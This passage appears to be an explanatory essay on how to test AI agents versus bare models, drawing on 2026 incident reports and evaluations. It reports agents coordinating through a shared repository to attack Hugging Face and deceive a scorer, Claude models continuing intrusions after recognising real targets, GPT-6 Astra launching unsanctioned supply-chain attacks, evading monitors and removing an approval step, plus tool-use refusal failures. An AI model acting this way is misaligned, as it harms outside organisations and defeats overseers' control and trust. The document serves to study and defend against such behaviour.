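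Rodríguez and colleagues then found that they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity, whether or not the models had tools, so the relevant information hadn't been lost. But when the models had tools, a refusal required a much stronger internal signal of harm. Safety training may have taught the models mainly to refuse in words, which would explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't test the cause.

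Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because a language model judged the replies in conversation, while a program looked for relevant tool calls in the conditions with tools. The study also switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible, so a model that reasons before it acts might do better.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, reached a similar result with five open models and 384 harmful requests per model, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often the version with tools led to an unsafe call:

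$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, and about 150 of those led to an unsafe call. Command R's low figure is weak evidence that it is safe, because the model made a tool call on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

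This study is weaker evidence that the tools themselves caused the change, because the requests named specific tools in the versions with tools but not in the chat versions. Chance may also explain part of the change. If a model's answers to the same request vary between attempts, some requests it refused once in chat would have succeeded on a second try without tools.

The paper's more useful result for engineers is that the harness affects divergence. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, lowered divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised it from 25 to 49 percent for Mistral 7B. A few sentences that the model's developer may never see can therefore change divergence as much as choosing a different model.

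Commercial models show a smaller change. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that accept images as well as text. Open models failed to refuse 40.7 percent of harmful requests without tools and 47.7 percent with them. For commercial models, the rates were 22.1 and 26.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which failed least often without tools, went from 13.6 to 18.1 percent. The requests and tools differed from those in the other two studies, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller change comes from better training.

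### Failure categories for groups of agents

In a group, one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so an unchecked mistake can spread from one agent to the next. The best-known attempt to classify these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. (An LLM is a large language model.) *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, for an early version, expert annotators studied how five multi-agent software frameworks handled 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that the researchers then used a language model as a judge to label far more records than people could read. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

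The 14 failures fall into three categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes the examples below and applies the same scheme to other agents.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design and specification | An agent disobeys the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent drifts from its task, doesn't ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores another agent's input |
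| Checking the result | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

Failures classed as "misalignment between agents" don't necessarily require more than one agent, because an agent working alone can also drift from its task or fail to ask a necessary question. For the agents in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, this category accounted for 32.3 percent of failures. Drifting and not asking for clarification made up 14.2 percentage points of that, while withholding information and ignoring another agent's input made up only 2.7. These proportions may differ for other groups of agents.

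Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable people can fail in a badly designed organization. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this argument to justify adding redundancy and voting instead of improving each agent. The comparison with organizations is plausible, but a list of failures can't prove it. Researchers would need to give the same tasks to a single agent and a group, or put a better model into an unchanged group and see which failures remain. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares three models and finds consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of model matters too.

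Studying only failures makes it hard to tell what caused them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies breakdowns in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Like inquiries into lost spacecraft, it leaves out the successes. If agents in groups that reach the right answer ignore each other's messages just as often, ignored messages probably didn't cause the failures.

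### What 1,200 agents did on shared infrastructure

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and closed environment, and intended to keep them apart. But the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

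*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Around 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems. An internal research model powered about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered most or all of the rest.

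The agents seem to have started cheating because some of the test's tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

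Some of what the agents did makes sense only in a group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing their task, so that the rest could learn from the results. After one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 to more than 90 percent.

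The group also spread a mistake. Agents had concluded from a research paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work to check how they obtained the answer. OpenAI used no such scorer, but much of the agents' later effort went into trying to deceive one. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received a perfect score within hours with answers they had already worked out by a forbidden shortcut.

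All this appeared in what OpenAI thought were tests of single agents. The shared repository connected the agents, as a common power supply connects units that passed their own tests, so the evaluation covered a higher level of assembly than its designers had planned.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. They base this on the agents' messages and about 1,300 detailed records of their work. Comparing the group with the same agents unable to communicate would give stronger evidence. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records. They caught it making errors and expect they missed others.

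Simple arithmetic shows why their judgment is plausible. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5 percent chance of making each one, independently of the others. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all three is about

$$1{,}200 \times 0.005^3 = 0.00015,$$

or 1 in 6,700. If they share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance that it gets all three is

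$$\left(1 - 0.995^{1200}\right)^3 = 0.993.$$

These numbers are invented, and real discoveries often depend on one another. But the example shows how an attack can be nearly impossible for separate agents and nearly certain once those agents communicate, even if no agent becomes more capable or more willing to break rules. An evaluator who watched 100 separate runs would most likely see one or two of the discoveries and have little reason to think them dangerous.

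### A test environment with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations.

The test required these models to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that provided the test environment had left the internet connection open, so the models reached real systems without having to break out. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise.

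The prompt's assumption that the environment was closed was false, and nobody had checked it. In a closed environment, many of the same actions would have passed the test and harmed no one. Because the connection was open, they became intrusions, including one that exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. The test environment is therefore part of the system under test, just as the satellite instrument's test set was when it supplied power that the spacecraft wouldn't provide.

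The environment doesn't explain everything, however, because the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued anyway. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, and published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.
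- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as people intend). That description fits how the models got access, but not Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behavior. The company is judging its own products, although it has discussed an independent review with METR.

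These incidents don't support a ranking of the models, because each model faced a different scenario and two of the three had only one run. The failure rate is also unknown, because the six should be divided by the number of runs in which a model came across a real system, not by 141,006, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

### Faults that a test of one model could have found

Researchers held the model fixed in the ARC-AGI-3 and refusal experiments so, apart from the doubts about wording and scoring, the changes they measured came from the surroundings. The two incidents, which were not experiments, mix effects of the surroundings with faults that a better test of the model could have found. Spacecraft engineers would call such faults escapes.

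| What happened | Lowest level at which a test could show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents went beyond the limits of an impossible task | One model with a simple harness and simulated tools | OpenAI's later test reproduces it |
| A model continued after recognizing a real target | One model with a simple harness and simulated tools | Opus 4.7 did so in four out of four runs |
| Agents pooled discoveries and joined a common attack | Several agents on shared infrastructure | Agents' records, but no controlled comparison |
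| An exercise reached real companies | The actual test environment, before any model runs | The connection was open |

Signs of the fault in the top row appeared well before July, in a single agent working on one task. On May 8, during a training run, the agent couldn't open some files that its task required, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through the same repository that the July agents used. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

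OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so 48 percent of the time. At that rate, five runs would have a 96 percent chance of showing the fault at least once. OpenAI knew what to look for when it built this test, but its evaluation had included impossible tasks all along.

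GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0 percent of cases, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which could mean 300 agents out of 10,000. That could be enough to start a message board, even if the rate is too low to show up in a test of one agent.

On June 27, before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents using the repository as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitoring the whole system had revealed agents answering each other, which a test of one model couldn't have shown.

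Testing a bare model can also make a deployed agent look more dangerous than it is. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its products' harness and system prompt can cut a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, this safety improvement is far larger than any change in the refusal studies. But OpenAI had left those protections out in July to measure what the models could do, and the attack took place without them.

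## Deciding what tests of a model alone can show about an agent

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that a product's harness and system prompt make break-ins much rarer. If so, testing the model without them can't show how often a customer's agent will break into systems, though it may show very well whether the model is able to. Evaluators have to decide which of these claims they want to support before they choose what to test.

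### From a claim to a set of tests

These steps adapt the procedure for spacecraft requirements to AI agents:

1. State the claim so that a test could contradict it. Say what the agent must or must not do, in which tasks, and how often.
2. List what the claim assumes about the agent's tools, permissions, memory and safeguards, and about other agents it can reach.
3. Test the model alone, with simulated tools, for anything that could sink the claim cheaply.
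4. Confirm the claim on the fullest version of the agent system that you can run without endangering anyone.
5. Write down which changes would make the results out of date, and which tests to repeat after each.

Evaluators usually learn more from a failure in step 3 than from a pass. If the model uploads a password file in a simple simulation, only the rest of the system can keep the same behavior from causing a real leak. If it doesn't, the evaluators have learned how the model behaves in the situations they simulated, but the finished agent may meet others.

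### A coding agent with access to private data

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent reads private code, runs commands and downloads software packages. The company claims that the agent will send private data, such as passwords or customer records, outside its network in fewer than one in 1,000 bug fixes. The table lists what that claim assumes.

| Item | Assumption | How it could be false |
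|---|---|---|
| Tools | No tool sends data out | A web search or a package request can carry data in its text |
| Permissions | The agent reaches only an internal package server | The server passes requests on to the internet |
| Memory | The agent still knows which files are private | A summary of earlier work leaves that out |
| Safeguards | A person approves every upload | An automatic reply counts as approval |
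| Other agents | None can read this agent's files | An agent with internet access shares the same storage |

For the cheap test, evaluators can plant fake passwords in copies of the code and count how often the model tries to send them somewhere. Some tasks should include a hidden instruction to upload a file, and some should be impossible without internet access, because the cheating in July 2026 seems to have started with impossible tasks.

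OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a similar test in office software such as email and sales tools. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose but left a safe way to complete each one. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often each model leaked data.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
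|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut leaks by 38 to 52 percent in the three older models but made no visible difference in Astra. A company that had measured the policy's benefit on Sol and then switched to Astra would have expected an improvement it didn't get. Leaks will be rarer in ordinary bug fixes than in tasks designed to provoke them. Still, 4.5 percent is 45 times the company's limit, so relying on the model's judgment and a few instructions would be unwise.

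The company also needs a barrier, and engineers can test most of it without any model. From inside the agent's environment, they can try to send out a harmless string by every route they can think of, including web requests, package requests and DNS lookups.

They then need to test the agent and the barrier together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found two flaws in the finished ChatGPT Agent that looked harmless until CAISI's team combined them with an attack on the agent's instructions. For the coding agent, the fullest safe test uses the real harness, prompt and permissions on a copy of the code with fake secrets. The surrounding network should block traffic at its outer edge and record all attempted outbound traffic.

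| Change after the test | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version under the same name | Model tests and full-system tests |
| New prompt, or a new way of summarizing earlier work | Full-system tests |
| New tool or wider permission | Barrier tests on the new route, then full-system tests |
| New filter or approval rule | Barrier tests, then full-system tests |
| Another agent on the same storage | Full-system tests with both agents running |
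| More time or computing per task | Model tests of ability, then full-system tests |

The last row is easy to overlook because the agent seems unchanged. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the limit on computing. An agent that gave up after an hour in the test may get around the barrier if it has a day.

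### From an error rate to the risk of a task

Suppose the agent tries to send private data in 0.1 percent of its actions, and a bug fix takes 200 actions. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one attempt per task is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} = 0.181,$$

or 18.1 percent. To stay below one task in 1,000 by good behavior alone, the agent could make such an attempt only once in about 200,000 actions.

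But errors often have a shared cause, which can make the calculation badly wrong. For example, 1 percent of tasks might involve a file with a hidden instruction that the agent obeys in 10 percent of its actions, with no attempts in other tasks. The average would still be 0.1 percent per action, but only 1 percent of tasks would be affected, with about 20 attempts in each. If a harmful software package instead reached every copy of the agent on one day in 100, nearly every task that day would go wrong, and an evaluator who tested on any other day would see no sign of the problem.

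Safeguards also change the chance of a leak. A filter that blocks a random 90 percent of attempts lowers it from 18.1 to 2.0 percent per task. But a blocked agent may try again in another way. If it makes up to ten tries for each piece of data, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, and the risk per task rises to about 12 percent.

A model test can measure how often models try again. OpenAI put models in work settings where they had just run into a barrier, such as an access error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The same filter would therefore probably protect the company better if the agent used Astra rather than Sol. The filter's misses may also share a cause. A filter that looks for passwords in plain text could stop nine out of ten attempts in a test but none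 by an agent that compresses files before sending them.

A network rule that blocks all outgoing traffic doesn't have this weakness. As long as the rule works, the agent's error rate has no effect on leaks, so the company's claim depends on the rule instead.

### What 1,000 clean runs leave open

Now suppose that the agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a leak. Let $p$ be the true chance of a leak per run. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce 1,000 clean runs only 5 percent of the time:

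$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

So the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent. At 1,000 bug fixes a day, that would be three leaks a day. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent, but evaluators often repeat the same scenario many times. Twenty repeats of 50 scenarios also make 1,000 runs, but if the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, they provide only 50 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 5.8 percent.

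Runs can also affect one another directly. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes AISI tests in which one agent left public messages on the software-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and used them. Evaluators who want independent runs have to remove what earlier runs left behind, which is hard on the open internet.

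### Is safety a property of a model?

Some researchers think model tests get too much attention. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that most of the field is wrong to look for safety in the model itself. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They see inherent limits in attacking models before release to find weaknesses, making their alignment less brittle, and regulating them by the amount of computing used in training.

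A request to write an email about an overdue bill looks the same whether it comes from a bank or a fraudster. The model receives only the request, while an email provider can see that the sender has written to 50,000 strangers. Kapoor's later comparison of agents across harnesses also supports this view, though it concerned accuracy and cost more than safety.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes the argument further with an app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". An engineer built that limit into the system, so the model inside can do nothing else, however intelligent or hostile it might be. The example is correct, but it is persuasive because the app can do so little. A coding agent needs a command line to be useful, and nobody can list everything it might do with one.

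A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket conclusion. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that deciding which takes skill. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make a similar distinction from a safety engineering perspective. Downstream safety concerns a particular use, such as a self-driving car on roads with a given layout and speed limit. Upstream safety concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

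One argument for testing a model upstream is that it may go into thousands of products. It would be wasteful for every buyer to search separately for the same fault, and many wouldn't search at all.

For some models, developers also release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. People who download them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, which leaves only the model's own properties, and users can change those too. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models worked as a safeguard, but one that might not survive further training by a user. A test of released weights should therefore include what the model could do after a determined user has modified it.

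Finally, people need to know about dangerous abilities before deployment. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticizes policies that treat advanced AI like an ordinary product. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, so a rule that applied only to finished products would have come too late.

The July attack also exposes a weakness in the comparison with computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for misuse, where a person wants the harm and the model lacks the context. But nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and an ordinary computer doesn't break into another company when its user gives it a task that is too hard. How readily a model does this depends on its surroundings, but models in the same surroundings also differ, so it makes sense to measure this tendency in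 the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this measurement can't show that an agent is safe.

### Two tests with the safeguards off

Developers usually deploy their most capable models behind classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests or actions and block them. AISI sometimes switches these off to find out what a model could do for a capable attacker, and notes that the public doesn't get the models in this form. How well the result supports a claim depends on whether the claim is about ability or behavior.

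For a recent test of ability, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the same calculation as for clean runs, this rules out a success rate below 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, because $0.78^{12}$ is about 0.05. A dozen runs can therefore firmly establish an ability, even though a thousand clean runs can't exclude a rare failure.

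The result applies only to that network and starting position. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences from a real company. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router settings gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. However, the models might have done better with better scaffolding or a larger budget.

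In September 2026, AISI reported a behavioral test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks on outsiders without being asked (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides harmful code in software that the real target uses.

They had a model write 100 scenarios. Each placed Astra partway through a difficult hacking exercise, usually with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The instructions named the parts of the network Astra was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be open by accident, but another model simulated the results of every action, so nothing could reach a real system. They ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

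Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities and sometimes sent the project useful changes first. Some runs ended while Astra was still struggling to open a fake account, so the rate might have been higher with more time.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. In 82 percent of those runs, Astra asked for permission to do something specific. The harness always replied automatically, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44 percent of the runs Astra treated this as permission. The reply is a standard feature of a widely used test harness. A harness that answered "no" might produce a much lower rate, though Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

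After they added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks in these ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The table shows which conclusions the results can support.

| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Support |
|---|---|
| Without its classifiers, it sometimes attacks outsiders unasked | Strong, within the simulation |
| It does so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Good for these scenarios, weak for others |
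| Clear instructions are enough to prevent it | Contradicted, by 4 of 49 runs |
| Customers' agents do it in 29 percent of their tasks | None, since the exercises were unusual and the classifiers were off |
| OpenAI's safeguards stop it | None, though Souly and colleagues think they would probably have blocked much of it |

The comparison with Sol needs care. Astra looks much more dangerous than Sol in this test, but in OpenAI's own test of whether models go beyond an authorized target, Sol made many attacks and Astra made none. Both tests used hard hacking tasks with the cyber safeguards off.

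Nobody has established why the results differ. AISI's scenarios mostly began with a record of failures and offered targets on the internet, while OpenAI's targets were part of the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI also penalizes cheating during training, and that training may carry over better to situations that look like cheating on a test. An evaluator with only one of these results would have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about the model. OpenAI says its result of zero doesn't establish how Astra would respect limits in real settings.

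### Current requirements for models and systems

Developers' own rules already divide testing between levels. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as those for helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so it makes sense to test the model without filters that would hide the ability.

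When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to protect the system around it. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says its safeguards must then deal with malicious users and with unauthorized actions by the model itself, during development as well as before deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls and began monitoring all agents based on Astra, including those in training and tests. It also promised security recommendations for outside testers.

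Official guidance for agents is at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. An international network of government AI institutes, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, finished its first guide to good evaluation practice only in July 2026. AISI (2026) reports that the members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents.

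After an incident in its own evaluations, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This requirement applies to the system, and evaluators have to meet it before they know anything about the model.

### Where the comparison with spacecraft fails

The two spacecraft rules are to test the whole as realistically as possible and to find faults in the smallest possible piece. Both depend on engineers knowing what each piece should do. A receiver's specification has perhaps a few hundred lines, and engineers can measure the receiver against every one. A model accepts almost any text and may do almost anything a computer user can, so no document covers all its correct behavior. OpenAI finds that misaligned behavior in coding often comes from eager models that treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

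Evaluators can partly solve this by listing what the agent may do and prohibiting everything else. AISI's extra line did this in words, with considerable but incomplete success. The coding agent's network can enforce the same rule by allowing only a short list of addresses, which gives engineers something close to a specification they can test.

A spacecraft also can't build itself a new radio after launch, whereas an agent can build itself new tools after deployment. Help Net Security reports that the models in the Zero Energy test built or repaired their own tools. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval step. Any earlier test of Astra's own permissions would show little about that helper.

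Engineers can't test tools and agents that don't exist yet, but they can test a limit that will apply to all of them. If the coding agent can't open an outside connection, and no helper program it starts can have wider permissions than it has, then its helpers can't open one either. This resembles the limit on coupling that each spacecraft company could check on its own unit. The limit holds as long as nobody grants exceptions and the agent can't change the rule. A helper with the right to edit network settings would break it.

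A receiver responds to temperature and pressure, whether the cold comes from space or from the refrigerated wall of a vacuum chamber. But a model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, so making a test more realistic has the additional purpose in AI of hiding those signs.

Yet the most realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself cause the harm being tested for. Spacecraft tests can injure people near the hardware, but they rarely affect people elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access and switched off their classifiers to match what a real attacker might have. Agents submitted harmful code to an open-source project and tried to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The programmer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and disabled classifiers would attack real targets.

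### Simulation and staged release

One answer is to simulate the outside world, as Souly and colleagues did. They acknowledge that Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, found genuine mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes gave these mistakes as a reason for attacking. If Astra attacks only when it is sure that nobody can be hurt, the 29 percent has little bearing on how it would behave in deployment.

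However, Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and it sometimes found signs of simulation that weren't there. For example, it claimed that a 64-character code had 63 characters and must be fake. An agent that makes this mistake in a simulation could make it on the real internet.

An earlier, less realistic version of the test also suggests that Astra didn't attack mainly because it recognized the simulation. In that version, which OpenAI's system card describes, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. If recognizing the simulation had been the main cause, better realism should have lowered the rate, but the rate in the later version was 29 percent. This is weak evidence, because AISI may have changed other things between the versions or counted attacks differently.

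Developers can make simulations more realistic by starting from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, cut each conversation off partway through, and had Astra continue for one turn in the real harness with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 severe actions, or 0.063 percent, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model was asked to tell the original continuation from the simulated one, it chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

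This is probably the closest of these tests to a whole-spacecraft test, but it covers only one turn, so it can't show problems that build up over hours. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 0.76 percent of the original conversations, most likely because something in the simulation looked wrong. The monitor also reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from customers' work.

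The other answer is to release the agent in stages, starting with a few users. OpenAI did this inside the company with Astra, giving a few employees access before others. Real use removes most doubts about realism, but small stages can miss rare faults. At the simulated rate of 0.063 percent, 1,000 tasks would have a 53 percent chance of showing no severe action at all. With 10,000 tasks that chance falls to about 0.2 percent, but by then the agent would probably have taken about six severe actions affecting real users. The developer also has to notice these actions and be able to withdraw the agent. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded.

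The company with the coding agent can limit the harm from learning this way. It could start with code that is already public and plant fake passwords in it, so that a leak would be visible and harmless. It could then let the agent read one private project with network access blocked, and allow outside addresses one at a time. If the recorded attempts rise after a step, the company knows which permission to take back.
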